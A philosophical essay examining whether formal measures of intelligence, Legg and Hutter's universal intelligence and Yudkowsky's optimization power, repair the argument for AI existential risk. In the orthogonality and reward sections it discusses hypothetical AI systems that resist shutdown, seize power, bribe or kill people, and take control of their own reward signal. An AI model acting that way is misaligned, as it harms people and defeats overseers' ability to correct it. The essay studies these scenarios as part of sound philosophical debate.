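# Can a single formal measure of intelligence remove the equivocation from arguments for AI risk?

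## What is the charge of equivocation, and what would answer it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or some other disaster from which humanity could not recover. The best-known philosophical argument for taking it seriously goes back to a 1965 article by the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans at all intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 article and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title is his term for an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest.

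Arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the word "intelligence", and some philosophers doubt that it means the same thing each time. If they are right, the conclusions do not follow, even if each step looks plausible by itself. One remedy would be to choose a single formal measure of intelligence, a definition that assigns a number to any agent, and use it throughout the argument. Whether that would help depends on what the error is, and the critics do not all agree about that.

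### The standard argument

Two philosophers at Eindhoven, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the literature to two premises and a conclusion:

- **Singularity claim.** Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- **Orthogonality thesis.** Whatever an agent's level of intelligence, it could have any goals at all.
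- **Conclusion.** Humanity therefore faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

Bostrom took the term "orthogonality" from geometry. Intelligence is one axis, final goals are the other, and there are possible agents at every point of the plane. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom's usual example of a bizarre one is making as many paperclips as possible. His wording is slightly softer than the version above, since he pairs "more or less" any level of intelligence with "more or less" any goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) read this hedge as describing what we should typically expect to be possible, with room for exceptions. The argument needs some such thesis because a superintelligent system that was bound to be benevolent would be no threat, or at least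 not one we should call a risk.

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Equivocation, the use of one word in two senses within an argument, destroys validity in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose Anna has a doctorate in history, and someone argues that Anna is a doctor, that doctors may prescribe antibiotics, and that Anna may therefore prescribe antibiotics. Both premises are true in the sense a listener would naturally give them, but the conclusion is false. Using either sense of "doctor" throughout makes the argument valid but one premise false, because Anna is not a physician and most people with doctorates are not allowed to prescribe antibiotics.

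Müller and Cannon think the argument for AI risk is in the same position. They believe both premises are true, but each in a different sense of "intelligence".

Müller and Cannon argue that when people accept the singularity claim, they imagine an agent like us but with more general intelligence, meaning human-like ability across all domains, including the ability to reflect on one's own goals. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for a narrower instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding effective means to given goals. Bostrom explicitly uses this instrumental sense when he states the thesis. Müller and Cannon find the same notion in the work of the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in classical decision theory. In decision theory, an agent assigns a utility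 to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each action and picks the action with the highest total. This procedure takes the utilities as given and doesn't assess whether they are the right ones.

One reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of means-ends reasoning is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of a superintelligent agent's intelligence. The other part, reflection on goals, might well constrain which goals the agent keeps.

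### The dilemma

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the singularity claim survives, but the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them and act accordingly. Someone brought up to value counting grains of sand above all else could come to doubt that this was a good way to spend a life. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same, and Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume that it would not.

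If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis is safe but the singularity claim looks doubtful. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already exceed every human at finding good moves, and nobody fears that they will seize the world. A chess program has no information about anything beyond its sixty-four squares. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous because, to play better, it acquires computing power, secures its electricity supply and perhaps removes the people who might switch it off. But Müller and Cannon point out that to do any of this, the computer has to go outside the "frame" of chess, meaning the range of things that it treats as relevant to its problem.

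They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays the same, roughly to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one engagement in order to win the war. Calling both "problem solving" misses what the general does. A dangerous AI would have to resemble the general, and it is unclear why an AI that can redefine its problem so freely would not also ask whether its final goal is worth pursuing.

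Müller and Cannon imagine a system, AlphaGo+++, with superhuman skill at maximizing expected utility and the goal of winning at Go. Believers in AI risk readily credit it with thoughts such as that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that its chances improve as it dominates the world, and that it should kill all humans. The same people are supposed to hold that it could not have other thoughts, such as that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination may involve suffering and the violation of rights, that some things matter more than Go, and that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Müller and Cannon find this line between the thoughts it can and cannot have arbitrary.

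The thoughts in the second group differ in kind, however. The claim that domination involves suffering is factual, and any system that understands the world well enough to achieve domination could presumably work it out. Consistency among goals is useful to an agent whatever its goals are. The remaining thoughts are judgements about which ends deserve pursuit, and the dispute is really about these.

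### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. His September 2021 draft, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that each premise requires only instrumental intelligence. His reply builds on four possibilities that Müller and Cannon had raised and dismissed. A superintelligent agent with a terrible goal might be (I) unable to reflect on it; (II) able to reflect on it but not inclined to; (III) willing to reflect on it but never to revise it; or (IV) willing to revise it but not to act on the revision.

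Häggström himself rejects (I) and (IV). He rejects (I) because Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains, including ethical reasoning, so a superintelligent agent can certainly reflect. He rejects (IV) because an AI's goal is whatever the system acts to achieve, so an agent that didn't act on a revised goal would not have revised it. He is undecided on (II). The agent will reflect a great deal on its instrumental goals, which are steps toward its final goal, because choosing them well is a large part of intelligence. It is unclear how often the agent would reconsider its final goal, and this may depend on how its designers build it.

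Häggström's case rests on (III). Suppose that a paperclip maximizer considers switching its goal to ecosystem preservation. It judges the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips. Switching would almost always lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. In one strange exception, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find unless the maximizer rewrites its own goal to ecosystem preservation. In return, the AI offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer accepts because this means more paperclips, so it uses means-ends reasoning even when it gives up its goal. Häggström says that he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal.

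In discussing AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes two senses of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a system that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is. Every thought on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, but some need not be strongly accessible, because greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is false if "utility" means games of Go won, so a very intelligent Go player will reject it.

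This largely answers the charge that the boundary is arbitrary. The boundary lies between understanding a consideration and acting on it, and an agent does not cross it merely by taking a wider view of its situation. Häggström's reply is less complete on how a game-playing program would come to operate outside its game, since he starts from a system that is already superintelligent. But the quality AlphaGo lacks seems to be breadth, the ability to pursue its goals in many environments, including the physical and social world. Breadth in this sense does not require a system to judge which goals are worth having, so there may be a notion of intelligence that is both instrumental and wide.

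Häggström concedes that his argument fails if three contested views, which he collectively calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, are all true. These are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (cognitivism, in his usage), and that any such agent who knows them must act on them (internalism). If all three were true, the paperclip maximizer would find out that its goal was wrong and drop it. He also admits to some circularity. When a colleague asked why the maximizer could not discover a worthier goal, he answered that paperclips would then never have been its final goal. This answer presupposes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute.

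He is sceptical of the package but assigns it a probability above zero, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if the package is true, it doesn't guarantee safety. If objective morality requires maximizing pleasure, a superintelligent agent might have moral reason to convert everything, including human brains, into matter that feels more pleasure.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks that Häggström concedes too much. Dung argues that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can accept that some people understand ethical theory very well but feel no motivation to behave well; they deny only that such people sincerely judge that they ought to. Internalism therefore allows for an AI that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the declaration was not a genuine moral judgement,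 which Dung remarks is not comforting.

Dung also disagrees with Müller and Cannon about what the orthogonality thesis covers. They considered the idea that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, but treated it as an extra premise that would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis superfluous. On Dung's reading, the idea is much closer to the thesis itself, which concerns intelligence and final goals and allows a superintelligence to be the best moral reasoner there is. Bostrom's wording supports Dung's reading. People do revise goals that look final, but Dung suggests that their truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning.

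Dung thinks that refuting the thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or acquire certain problem-solving abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes close to attempting this. It rejects any absolute separation of intelligence from values, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a reasonable account of organisms, but engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system on almost any reward function. Dung cites video-game agents that became very good at collecting points by moving endlessly in circles. He says it is an open question whether ability across a wide range of real-world tasks could also develop from training on almost any reward.

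### Cognitive ability and the power to achieve goals

Another ambiguity lies within the singularity claim itself, so Häggström's reply does not address it. "Intelligence" can mean cognitive ability, roughly what goes on in a head or a computer, or it can mean the power to achieve goals in general. Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, distinguishes the two. He writes that IQ does not measure all cognitive abilities, and that cognitive abilities are only one part of what enables us to achieve the goals we do. For example, a brilliant surgeon on a desert island will save fewer patients than a mediocre one with a hospital.

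Writers who worry about AI also make this distinction. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and cooperating. He writes that these abilities, used within the culture and technology that people inherit and create, have given humans collectively the power to transform the world. He adds that "very little will rest on the term", and not resting an argument on the word is one way to avoid equivocation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that superhuman cognitive performance does not by itself establish existential danger. A model that only produces text has few direct means of action, though people or software may act on its output, while a cognitively modest system can matter enormously if it has a critical operational role. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion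 *disentangling competence and intelligence* finds a similar gap in people with weak wills, who may be highly intelligent but bad at getting what they want because they do not follow through.

Dividing the singularity claim into two premises helps show where the equivocation occurs. The *growth premise* is that AI systems will come to greatly exceed humans in intelligence, perhaps by improving themselves. The *danger premise* is that a system far more intelligent than humans could escape human control and determine what happens. Müller and Cannon wrote "would", but "could" is enough because the conclusion asserts only a risk.

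Evidence for growth is mostly evidence about cognitive ability. Carlsmith points to machines that match or surpass people at calculation, games and image recognition. The mechanism for runaway growth is cognitive too. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* describes the common expectation that machines will take over the design of smarter machines, so that human slowness no longer holds development back. Danger, however, depends on power relative to humanity with its institutions and computers, which is much more formidable than one unaided brain. Someone who establishes growth in cognitive ability, then infers danger as if they had established growth in power, equivocates on "intelligence" as the argument about Anna did on "doctor". The inference might still be right, since enough cognitive ability may well bring power with it, but that claim needs its own support.

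### What a repair must do

A stipulated definition would remove both ambiguities. If "superintelligent" means "scores far above humans on a chosen measure", the growth premise becomes the claim that AI systems will reach such scores, and the danger premise becomes the claim that a system with such a score could escape control and determine what happens. The orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that more or less any score can go with more or less any final goal. The argument also needs an assumption that the three-line version leaves unstated, which is that some of the goals such a system might realistically have would be fatal to us if it pursued them with that much power. With that assumption added, the conclusion follows, because the definition gives "superintelligent" the same sense in every premise.

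Stipulating a single measure of intelligence can make the argument valid, but it doesn't make the premises true. If the measure is arithmetic operations per second, the growth premise has been true for decades and the orthogonality thesis is hard to doubt, but the danger premise is absurd, because a pocket calculator outscores everyone alive. If the measure is the power to defeat all human attempts at control, the danger premise is true by definition, but the whole dispute is then about the growth premise, which benchmark results no longer obviously support. A measure that gave credit for pursuing good ends would make the orthogonality thesis false.

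Some disagreements will remain however intelligence is defined. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, but a risk worth acting on requires a claim about likelihood. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which states the thesis in terms of means-ends reasoning, concludes from it only that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that AI systems will sometimes carry the wrong goal from training into new situations. But it denies that any known example comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require, and the choice of measure has no bearing on whether it is right about this.

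A successful repair therefore has to meet four conditions:

- The measure assigns a definite quantity to humans, to present AI systems and to the future systems that the argument concerns, so that "far above humans" has a clear sense.
- It is plausible that AI systems will come to exceed humans greatly in that quantity.
- It is plausible that a system which did so could escape human control and determine what happens.
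- It is plausible that more or less any amount of the quantity can go with more or less any final goal.

Even the condition that intelligence be a definite quantity is harder to meet than it looks. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, had already complained that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional without discussing it at length, and Häggström, who defends the argument, remarks in a footnote that intelligence has many dimensions. Legg and Hutter do offer a single number, an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. Their measure is a natural one to try first, since Müller and Cannon themselves cite its informal version as a model of instrumental intelligence.

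## How does universal intelligence give every agent one score?

Legg and Hutter (2007) began work on their formula in *Universal Intelligence* by selecting ten definitions of intelligence from psychologists that seemed to them to share a basic idea. The definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most mention some kind of success, and many stress learning or adapting, which an individual would not need if it knew in advance everything it would encounter. Legg and Hutter condensed these into the informal definition that Müller and Cannon quote, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

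This definition names no particular mental abilities. Reasoning, memory and planning count only to the extent that they help an agent succeed, so a machine that succeeded equally well by means unknown to human psychology would be just as intelligent. An IQ score only gives a person's standing relative to a population. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute number instead, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines keeps changing.

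### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent and its environment, meaning everything the agent interacts with, take turns. On each turn the environment produces an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of the exchange. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each possible history. It does not matter how the agent chooses its actions; Legg and Hutter let π stand for a computer program or for a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

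One of their examples is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the coins as they land are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a more intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess.

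Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal through reward, as animal trainers do when they reward the behaviour they want. They considered building a goal into each agent, but that would limit every agent to one goal. Telling the agent what to do would require language, and even a clever dog doesn't follow an explanation. With rewards, every agent has the same goal in a narrow sense, to collect as much reward as possible, but what it has to do to get the reward depends on the environment. Ordinary chess and a version that rewards the loser are different environments, although the pieces move the same way.

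Which of two agents has the higher total reward can depend on when the total is taken. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second overtakes the first after 640 turns, so which did better depends on how much weight later rewards get.

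Researchers usually solve this by discounting, which means multiplying rewards by a fixed factor for every turn of delay. But any such factor limits how far ahead planning is useful. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan beyond about 20 turns, and for any limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without an adjustable setting, so they admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. How much of the reward comes early and how much comes late then depends on the environment.

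The coin game breaks this rule because a player could keep winning dollars forever. It would follow the rule if a correct guess earned 1/2 on the first toss, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. Always guessing one head would then have an expected total of 0.5, and always guessing two heads would have an expected total of 0.25. This expected total reward is the *value* of a policy in an environment, written V(π, μ), and it represents "ability to achieve" in the formula.

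Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" consists of every environment that keeps to the bound and whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a very short program can state the odds of a fair coin even though no program can predict its tosses. A larger class would include environments with no finite description. Nobody could use these in a computer test, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter think the restriction to computable environments excludes little of importance, because standard physics contains no law that is uncomputable in this sense.

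### Why simple environments count for more

Because there are infinitely many computable environments, giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by asking what an intelligent agent would do when it doesn't know which environment it is in.

Many hypotheses always fit what the agent has seen so far. On an intelligence test, the expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Nobody answers 58, because people prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, which is the principle of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter regard the ability to use this principle as an important part of intelligence.

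Following Occam's razor sometimes leads to disaster. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter say that yes was still the intelligent answer, and that a measure of intelligence should therefore reward the use of Occam's razor on average. Universal intelligence does this by giving simple environments more weight, so the hypotheses that Occam's razor favours matter most to the score.

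Weighting environments by simplicity requires a measure of how simple each one is. *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero repeatedly. A string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high K, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by such a program. Program lengths depend on the *reference machine*, the universal computer (in effect the programming language) for which the programs are written, and the choice of machine can change how agents rank.

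Legg and Hutter represent each computable environment as a string, which is the environment's number, written in binary, in a list that a known procedure generates. The environment's complexity, K(μ), is the complexity of this string. Its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit in the shortest program that produces the string halves the weight. One can think of the weight as the probability of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1/32 for a particular 5-bit program and 1/64 for a 6-bit one.

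The *universal intelligence* of an agent with policy π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum of its values in all the environments, each multiplied by its weight:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)**, where the sum runs over every environment μ in the class.

Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. Because an agent's value in each environment is also at most 1, Υ cannot exceed 1. This limit will matter for any claim that intelligence could explode.

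A simple example of the arithmetic has only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents. One is a generalist that does moderately well almost everywhere, and the other is a specialist that is perfect in C and poor elsewhere.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
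| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 0.2, or about 0.219. The specialist scores 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.03125 × 1.0, or about 0.069. Their unweighted averages are close, at 0.43 and 0.40, so the generalist's large lead comes from the weighting. A perfect value in C adds only 0.031 to an agent's score, the same as raising its value in A by 0.125.

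A real calculation would have to include infinitely many environments, not just these three. But the example shows that the formula doesn't reward breadth as such. An agent that earned 1 in A and nothing anywhere else would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. A broad agent scores higher only if it also does well in the simple environments, because the weights shrink quickly as environments become more complex. An environment that takes 30 more bits to describe than another has about a billionth of its weight.

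### Complexity and difficulty

Universal intelligence gives complex environments little weight, which may seem odd because people tend to think of intelligence as the ability to cope with complexity. Legg and Hutter answer that a complex environment need not be difficult. They describe one in which the agent's actions affect its observations in complex ways and the reward is always as high as possible, whatever the agent does. The shortest program for this environment is long, and an agent would have a hard time predicting its next observation. But every policy is optimal, even doing nothing. In the natural sense of difficulty, a problem is hard if even its simplest good solution is complex, so this environment is trivially easy.

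They could have based the weights on difficulty in this sense, but they use the complexity of the environment because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between hypotheses about how the world works. Such hypotheses cover more than the parts of the world that affect an agent's reward, and an agent trying to work out where it is doesn't yet know which parts those are. If the aim is to reward agents for using Occam's razor well, the weights have to be based on the complexity of the whole environment that the hypotheses describe.

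That is a good reason if one accepts the aim. But with these weights, Υ measures how well an agent would do on average if each environment's probability were proportional to its weight, making simple environments more probable. Someone interested in how an agent handles hard problems would choose different weights, and the informal definition allows this because it requires only a wide range of environments.

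A measure of general intelligence has to give some problems more weight than others. Critics have objected that the "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. According to the theorem, roughly, no general method of solving problems does better on average than any other if all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because they don't count all problems equally. An agent can be generally intelligent on their definition only because the definition gives more weight to worlds with patterns that an agent can find.

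### Where particular agents come

Legg and Hutter apply the measure to a series of imaginary and real agents. They use the formula to argue which agents must rank above others, without calculating any scores.

An agent that acts at random scores the lowest, except for agents that are trying to fail. It earns some reward, because a few environments give rewards whatever the agent does, but it doesn't exploit even the simplest patterns.

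Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, also gets a very low score. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue is no good at anything else. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

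They rank a very basic learner above both. It keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This agent would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it picks up simple regularities in a huge number of environments, and simple environments have most of the weight in the score.

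They then improve the learner in two steps. In one environment there is nothing to observe, and the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic learner can't discover this because it keeps no record of its last action. A second learner can, because its table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards. Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns a larger reward. Rewards halve each turn to respect the bound, but over any two turns climbing and sliding still earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that looks only at its next reward stays at the bottom except when it climbs by chance. A third learner climbs because it adds up its estimates for the next two turns.

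Each learner can do what the one before it could and more, so their scores should reasonably rise in the same order, and most people would agree with the ranking. But these arguments are informal and concern what holds "in general". The class also includes environments where the habits added by each improvement reduce reward, and Legg and Hutter don't prove that these environments have too little weight to matter. They also say that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish by theory which has the higher score.

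People are among those more complex agents. Legg and Hutter write that a human should do well in extremely simple environments, but that it is hard to know how well one would do in more complex ones. Much of the brain is built to process information from eyes, ears and skin, while the environments in the sum supply only symbols. They raise the possibility that humans don't have much universal intelligence compared with some machine learning algorithms, and conclude that only experiments could settle the question. This is a problem for the argument about AI risk, because the growth premise and the danger premise both concern systems far above humans, and we can't tell from the definition alone where humans fall on the scale.

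### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The highest score on the scale belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter (2003) described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* several years before he and Legg published the measure. He pointed out that unlimited computing power would not by itself solve artificial intelligence. It would make perfect chess trivial, because a machine could search every line of play, but it would not produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has said precisely what those problems are. He offered AIXI as a precise statement of the general problem.

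An agent that knows which environment it is in can use ordinary decision theory to choose the policy with the highest expected total reward. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it uses a mixture of all the computable ones, giving more weight to simpler environments. Hutter took this approach from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which uses the same kind of mixture to predict how a sequence will continue. As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight toward the environments that made them more likely and drops those they rule out. Before each action, it considers every way the interaction could continue in every remaining environment, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way.

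In the world with three environments, AIXI would start by giving A twice the weight of B and eight times the weight of C, which makes their probabilities 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. Suppose that its first observation could never occur in A and is equally likely in B and C. AIXI then rules out A, and B remains four times as likely as C, so their probabilities become 4/5 and 1/5. If some action would reveal which of the two it was in, AIXI would take that action whenever it expected the knowledge to bring more reward later than the action gave up. It needs no separate instinct for curiosity, because exploring can raise its expected reward.

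AIXI has the highest possible Υ because it is defined as the agent that maximizes the reward one would expect to earn if the coin-tossing lottery had picked the environment. Υ is that expected reward, since it adds up an agent's value in each environment multiplied by 2^(−K). Another policy can still beat AIXI in a particular environment, as the dim player beats the sensible one at the thirteenth banknote, but it must do worse than AIXI elsewhere.

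AIXI ranks first because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. Its rank is therefore not independent evidence that Υ is a good measure of intelligence. Hutter's other results on AIXI are stronger evidence. Legg and Hutter report a proof that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this at all. That supports the claim that the top of the scale represents great ability, although no computer could run AIXI, because no program can compute K.

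### Why writers on AI risk took it up

People who worried about AI had their own reasons for wanting a definition like this. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite psychological research in which laypeople associate intelligence with being careful, reliable, socially competent and, in some cultures, modest, and dissociate it from dishonesty. Someone who thinks of intelligence this way will expect a superintelligent machine to be rather decent. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may turn out more moral than we are, citing as support the fact that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes.

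A definition in terms of achieving goals avoids these associations. It applies to people, animals and machines, and implies nothing about honesty or modesty. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also use Legg and Hutter's survey of definitions to explain what they mean by intelligence.

Such a definition is useful for arguments like the one Fox and Shulman (2010) made in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. They examined three ways greater intelligence might lead a system to treat people well: it might find good behaviour useful, acquire a lasting disposition toward it, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that these routes were either insufficient or unlikely to work without deliberate design. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010; not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) summarized a talk by Fox on the same theme. Fox argued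 that good behaviour is useful when others can monitor, punish and reward you, and that we may not be able to do that to a superintelligence.

Υ makes this reasoning exact. Kindness or cruelty raises an agent's score only in environments that reward it. Critics object that a giant look-up table of prepared answers might score well without real intelligence, or that a system might perform well without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that what goes on inside an agent matters only if it affects performance. A writer on AI risk can give the same reply, because a machine that took control of the world would be just as dangerous without understanding or consciousness.

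The formula suits these writers less well than the informal definition it came from. Muehlhauser and Helm accept the informal version but call the formula only a preliminary step. They object, among other things, that it puts the agent outside the physical world it acts on. They also object to how it handles goals. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework pursues a reward signal, and a clever enough agent might seize control of the signal and ignore the task it was supposed to represent. Legg and Hutter concede that their framework would be meaningless if agents had complete control over their own rewards, and compare such an agent to a person taking drugs. The paperclip maximizer, however, wants paperclips to exist, and a signal that they exist would be no substitute. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted a measure that covers such goals about the state of the world.

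## What does optimization power measure?

A goal about the state of the world amounts to a ranking of the ways the world could turn out. A paperclip maximizer, for example, ranks them by how many paperclips exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, based a measure on such rankings in his October 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*. He reasoned that a powerful agent steers the world toward outcomes it ranks highly, and that we can calculate how small that set of outcomes is.

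### Counting in bits

The calculation needs the agent's ranking and a weight for each possible outcome. If there are finitely many outcomes, the simplest choice is to weight them equally. Take all the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it reached, including that one, and divide their combined weight by the weight of all outcomes. The result is the share of outcomes at least as good, which is also the chance that a random draw would have done as well. *Optimization power* is the negative base-2 logarithm of this share:

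**optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)**

Suppose there are 1,048,576 (2²⁰) equally weighted outcomes. An agent that reaches the best one has hit a target of 1 in 2²⁰ and scores 20 bits. An agent that reaches only the 1,024th best has hit a target of 1 in 1,024 and scores 10 bits. The worst outcome scores 0. Each additional bit halves the size of the target. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the targets of real optimization are tiny. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

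He interprets the weights as the probabilities the outcomes would have if nothing were optimizing. The score then measures how surprising such a good result would be without an optimizer.

Optimization power does not measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely, setting it correctly takes one bit. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next toss. The AI scores about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a shell of machinery around the sun to power its checks that the coin is really gone.

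### From power to intelligence

Yudkowsky's post ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so he did not equate it with bits of optimization power alone. He explained why he added "efficient" and "cross-domain" the next day.

The term "cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. If Kasparov had been free to beat Deep Blue by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted it.

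Yudkowsky includes "efficient" in his definition because of evolution, which works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it needed millions of real experiments to do so, and he considers it extremely stupid by human standards. He suggests dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it used. This also answers the economist Robin Hanson, who had asked how optimization power differs from wealth, since money also lets people achieve unlikely goals. By Yudkowsky's measure, someone who achieves more only by spending more is not more intelligent.

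Muehlhauser and Salamon adopt the definition in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They consider two agents that are equally able to shape the world to their preferences, although one needs much more computing time. Both have the same optimization power, but the one that needs less time seems more intelligent, so they define intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used. They then list advantages that would let machines far surpass us, including more hardware than fits in a skull, signals that travel faster than those in nerves, and easy copying.

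Extra hardware fits this definition badly because it lets a system achieve more but also increases the resources that its optimization power is divided by. A reader of a draft said that more computing resources would increase optimization power and not intelligence, and asked the writers to stick to their own definition. Counting extra hardware as added intelligence means going back to optimization power alone, so a stipulated definition prevents equivocation only if the writer keeps to it. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, kept the ratio as a working definition and acknowledged that it was imprecise.

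### Which outcomes, and with what weights?

The number of bits depends on how we divide up the possibilities, even if the agent and the world stay the same. If we merge the same 1,048,576 outcomes into 1,024 equal groups, perhaps because the differences within a group seem too small to record, reaching the best group is worth 10 bits, although reaching the best outcome was worth 20.

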